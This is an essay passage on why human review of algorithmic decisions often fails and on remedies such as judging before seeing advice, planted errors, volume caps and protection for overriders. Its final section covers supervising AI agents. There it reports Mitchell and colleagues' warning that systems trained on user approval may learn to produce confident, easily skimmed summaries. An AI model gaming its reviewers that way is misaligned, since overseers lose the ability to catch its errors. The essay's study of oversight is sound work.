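Ben Green drew a harsher conclusion in his 2021 paper than that some offices add a nominal human. His argument runs as follows:

1. The evidence suggests that people can't reliably do what oversight rules ask of them.
2. Under those rules, an agency may adopt a controversial tool because a person will check its output.
3. So the rules lend legitimacy to flawed tools without fixing them, and they shift the blame from agencies and suppliers to front-line staff.

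Green therefore proposes shifting the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting a tool, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for this kind of decision at all and show evidence that its planned oversight will work. The public would then have to review and approve the agency's case. This might have stopped Poland's profiling system before it started, since the flaws in its data and formula did not depend on how clerks behaved.

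Doctors have begun to make related complaints. According to HIFA's *The Lancet* (2026), Abulibdeh and colleagues argue in a viewpoint that human-in-the-loop oversight in health care is more "symbolic reassurance" than substantive protection.

A defender of oversight rules could reply that Green's first premise is too sweeping. The child welfare workers in Allegheny County did resist wrong scores, and any office would be worse off without Reviewer A. These examples weaken Green's argument, but they support his proposal just as much, because an agency with good reviewers could show that it has them.

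The objection that the proof may not exist yet is harder to answer. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most work on oversight is conceptual or based on artificial tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to study real settings. A benefits office would have to produce its own evidence, for example by running the tool on closed cases with known outcomes. Even a good result would describe only officers who were new to the tool. Their performance may change with long use, so the office would have to repeat the test.

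The demand also does harm if the tool is good, because it delays the tool's use. If officers alone decide 930 of every 1,000 applications correctly and Reviewer A with the tool decides 970 correctly, the delay leads to 40 avoidable errors per 1,000 applications. That is a reason to keep the test short. Two weeks with planted errors seems reasonable to ask of an agency that offers human review as its safeguard. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, proposes much the same for companies, along with thresholds at which the machine must defer.

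The parties would still have to agree on what it means for review to work. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), a study of doctors and a failing AI, suggests two standards. Oversight succeeds if the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or if they do no worse than the person alone. On average, the pooled experiments meet the second, lower standard but not the first. If an agency would otherwise automate the decision and defends the reviewer as a way of catching errors, it should have to show that the reviewer and the AI together do better than the AI alone.

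### Remedies and what they interrupt

When an office finds that its reviewers are missing errors, which remedy is worth trying depends on why they miss them. They may have learned something false, such as that unopened files contain no errors. They may have formed a habit of approving, or stopped noticing what is on the screen. The time estimates below are illustrative and assume, as before, that reading a file takes 3 minutes and that an officer has 35 hours for 1,000 applications.

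| Remedy | What it mainly interrupts | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the recommendation | Approval habit | 50 hours of reading, 15 more than he has |
| Explanations with feedback | False learning | 3 hours to read 1,000 short explanations, plus the work of establishing outcomes |
| Planted errors | False learning and dulled attention | 1 hour for 20 cases, plus preparation |
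| A cap of 700 applications a week | Dulled attention | 15 hours of a colleague's time |
| A weekly morning without the tool | Approval habit | 3.5 hours for about 70 files |
| Protection for those who override | The reward for approving | 2 hours for a manager to reread 40 overrides |

### Judging before seeing the advice

If the screen first shows the file without the tool's recommendation, the officer has to reach his own answer from the documents rather than confirm the tool's. He can then use the recommendation to correct his answer, without it having influenced what he looked for. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing.

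The best-known evidence for designs that make people think first comes from Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021), who found that people relied less on wrong AI advice with these designs than when they were simply given the advice with an explanation. Raees and Papangelis count that experiment among the positive results in their review. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians who saw an AI's suggestion before forming their own view became more likely to defer to it.

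Schlicker and colleagues tested the idea under much worse conditions. They asked 48 people, whom they call physicians although 18 were final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, which an AI system also did. The participants read that the system had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, but in the experiment its accuracy fell from 90 per cent in the first ten cases to 60, 50 and then zero per cent in the following sets of ten. In the last ten cases, the picture on the screen did not match the sound. Half the participants saw the AI's answer first. The others gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and could then revise theirs.

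Participants' accuracy fell from about 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. In the last block the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants could be right only by contradicting it. Those who judged before seeing the AI's answer contradicted it in 52 per cent of cases, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw its answer first. After the experiment, only 12.5 per cent mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5 per cent said they had noticed them.

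With 24 people in each group and widely scattered scores, the 13-point gap is weak evidence that judging first does harm. It is clearer that people who judged first gave up correct answers in the later blocks after seeing the AI's wrong ones, because their unaided answers did not get worse as the AI failed. Their confidence in their own diagnoses declined sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 per cent led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

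The two experiments contradict each other less than they seem to, because they made different comparisons. Buçinca and colleagues compared thinking first with getting advice and an explanation straight away, while Schlicker and colleagues compared two orders of the same steps as the AI's performance collapsed. A benefits tool that is wrong in one case in 20 is closer to the first block of the heart-sound trial than to the last. The trial also tested an isolated task in a laboratory, where participants could not examine a patient or consult other clinical information. An officer who holds a dismissal letter has better reason to stand by his answer than someone who thinks he heard a murmur.

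Having officers judge a case before they see the tool's recommendation can therefore break the habit of approving on sight, but it doesn't stop them from overrating the tool. An officer who still overrates it may form a sound opinion and then abandon it when the tool's recommendation differs.

The office could make better use of the officer's first answers by recording them. In the earlier example, the officer working alone and the tool would disagree about 90 of the 1,000 applications, with the officer right about 35 and the tool right about 55. The office could send all 90 to a colleague instead of asking him to reconsider them, and the colleague's review would take four and a half hours. The manager could also treat a sudden rise in disagreement as a sign that the tool had changed. In the heart-sound trial, first answers held steady while the AI went from mostly right to always wrong,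 so anyone comparing the two would have seen the malfunction that most participants missed. Schlicker and colleagues likewise expect hospitals and developers to be better able than individual doctors to detect such shifts.

Patients also seem to like the procedure. In experiments with written scenarios, *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* found that people's aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the physician made an independent assessment first. This is a reason to adopt the procedure even where it doesn't improve accuracy, as long as the physician doesn't abandon the assessment whenever the AI disagrees.

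### Explanations and feedback

An explanation is supposed to correct false learning by showing the officer why the tool recommends refusal and where it could be wrong. When Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments in 2024, they found that explanations made no significant difference. Their 2026 update linked explanations to larger gains over people working alone, but they call this analysis exploratory because experiments with explanations may also differ in other ways.

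*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis, offers a possible reason for the mixed results. Explanations were associated with better performance than either people or AI achieved alone when participants learned whether decisions had been right, and with losses when they did not. The comparison is between different experiments, so it does not prove that feedback made the difference. But the idea is plausible, because an officer who reads "income above limit" a thousand times and never hears about the errors learns only what refusals usually look like.

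An explanation can also be false. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Lahore by Qazi and colleagues in which 44 physicians could consult an AI on six written cases. Half the physicians received AI suggestions with planted errors in three of the cases. In one, the AI proposed the wrong disease and supported it with a muscle test result that the physicians had never been given. This group averaged 73.3 per cent on a score for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the group whose AI made no planted errors. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI answers.

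Bihorac also describes a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues with 457 clinicians. The clinicians' accuracy dropped by 11.3 percentage points when they saw biased predictions from an AI model, and highlighting the areas of the X-ray that the model had used did little to restore it. Clinicians can't easily tell from a highlighted area whether the model was right.

Feedback also has limits. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports experiments in which an AI wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a treatment. Physicians gave these patients the treatment more often and rated it as more effective for them, although the recoveries they saw were no different from other patients'. This happened even when the treatment did nothing for anyone. So sending officers a list of outcomes may not be enough. Somebody may also have to point out that refusals based on old wage records keep failing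 on appeal.

### Planted errors as a remedy

An officer who counts unopened files as successes needs evidence about those files, which the office can provide by planting errors among the files it sends him. Suppose he opens one file in five at random and catches 80 per cent of the errors he reads. Of 20 planted errors, he would catch about 3. If the office tells him that he missed the other 17, he can no longer believe that he finds nothing because the files contain no errors.

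Planted errors might also keep attention from fading, since an officer who knows that the next screen may be a test has a reason to look. Mitchell and colleagues, who call these errors canaries, draw on related research to propose that missing one should trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. The Lahore trial used planted errors to measure physicians' reasoning, so it does not show whether regular exposure to them makes people better at finding real errors.

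The office must make sure that no planted refusal reaches an applicant. It should also tell staff that the tests exist, because officers who discover them by accident may think the office is trying to catch them out. If the planted cases look alike, officers will learn to spot them. If the results count towards appraisals, some officers will start overriding anything suspicious, so they will catch more errors but also overturn more correct recommendations. An office that plants errors should therefore track both rates in the two-reviewers table.

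### Caps on volume and practice without the tool

A cap on how many applications an officer may decide in a day makes it possible to read them all. Time to assess the outputs is one of four conditions that van de Sande and colleagues set for oversight of medical AI, as summarised in Duke Health's *Comment*. Mitchell and colleagues add enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts that divide long supervision among several people. These measures don't ensure that a reviewer examines each case, and Karim would use a lighter load to answer more email. But without enough time, the other remedies fail even when the reviewer is Ruth.

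If the office can't pay for the extra 15 hours a week, it could divide the work differently. The tool could add up incomes and compare them with the limit, while the officer checks whether the wage data are current. In the 2026 meta-analysis, combinations in which people and AI handled different parts of a task did better than those without such a division. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues had found only three experiments that tried a fixed division of this kind, and the gain was too uncertain to rely on. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest automatic checks for anything that needs no judgment. But if the office left routine applications entirely to software, those decisions would be solely automated, and the legal duties for such decisions would apply.

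Practice without the tool removes the cue for the approval habit and gives the officer a chance to keep up his skill. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task unaided, partly so that someone in the organisation still understands the work. In *Chest auscultation*, an essay on digital stethoscopes, Melbye, Rudebeck and Pasterkamp (2026) suggest combining practice with use by comparing the AI's interpretation with what one has heard.

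The evidence for this remedy is mostly indirect. Some studies suggest that skills fade, but they don't show how much practice would preserve them. Officers who have absorbed the tool's mistake may also repeat it when they work alone, so somebody should check their unaided decisions against the facts. The office can then run the tool on the morning's 70 files afterwards to get a fresh estimate of its error rate. It can expect to find about three or four errors each week.

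### Protecting people who override

An office that makes overriding harder than confirming in effect rewards approval. It can remove that reward by no longer counting overrides against its officers and by dropping targets for the number of cases closed. It can also ask for written reasons for a random selection of confirmations, so that agreeing takes as much explaining as disagreeing. Mitchell and colleagues would also bar anyone who benefits from an approval from reviewing the case.

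In the Polish job centres, for example, many staff already thought the tool was useless, but the rules made it difficult for them to act on that opinion. Planted errors or a training course would have done little to help, because staff didn't need to be persuaded to trust the tool less.

Protecting Viktor or Reviewer B has a drawback, because it lets bad overrides through as easily as good ones. The office should protect a reviewer who looked at the case and gave a reason connected with it, even if the override later turns out to be wrong, but it need not protect someone who changes every refusal without reading the case. A manager can usually tell the two apart by rereading the file, which is a better use of her time than discussing the officer's agreement rate with him.

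### Supervising AI agents

An officer reviewing benefits applications sees one recommendation for each, but someone supervising an AI agent may have to follow a long chain of steps, each of which can change files or send data elsewhere. Mitchell and colleagues argue that current designs have supervisors approve prompt after prompt while the agent works faster than they can read, and that their attention and skill decline as a result.

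They want developers to give these supervisors' needs as much weight as the agent's abilities. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and then present all its changes together, so the person can judge how they fit. It could stop for explicit approval only before consequential actions, and offer alternatives instead of a single plan to accept or reject. Short questions at important moments, such as "What evidence would change your mind?", might keep the person thinking. Deployers would provide breaks, training and incentives. Many of these proposals draw on older automation research, but some are new and untested.

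One objection they consider is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. They answer that a search engine returns a page to read, whereas an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise as they happen. Another objection is that better explanations and logs would be enough. They accept that these help but doubt that tired people will read them. People may also dislike the remedies, since some evidence suggests that users prefer systems that let them rely on them too much.

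Mitchell and colleagues' most distinctive warning is that training AI systems on users' approval can make careful review even harder. Developers often treat approval as a sign of success, so if tired people approve whatever sounds confident, the system can learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk, without evidence of how often it happens.

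The same could happen to a much simpler tool, such as the benefits tool, if the supplier retrained it on past decisions and counted each confirmation as proof that the recommendation was right. Karim's confirmations would then train it to recommend refusing people because of outdated wage records. To prevent this, the supplier would have to train the tool on cases whose outcomes somebody had checked, or at least leave out confirmations by officers who had not opened the file.
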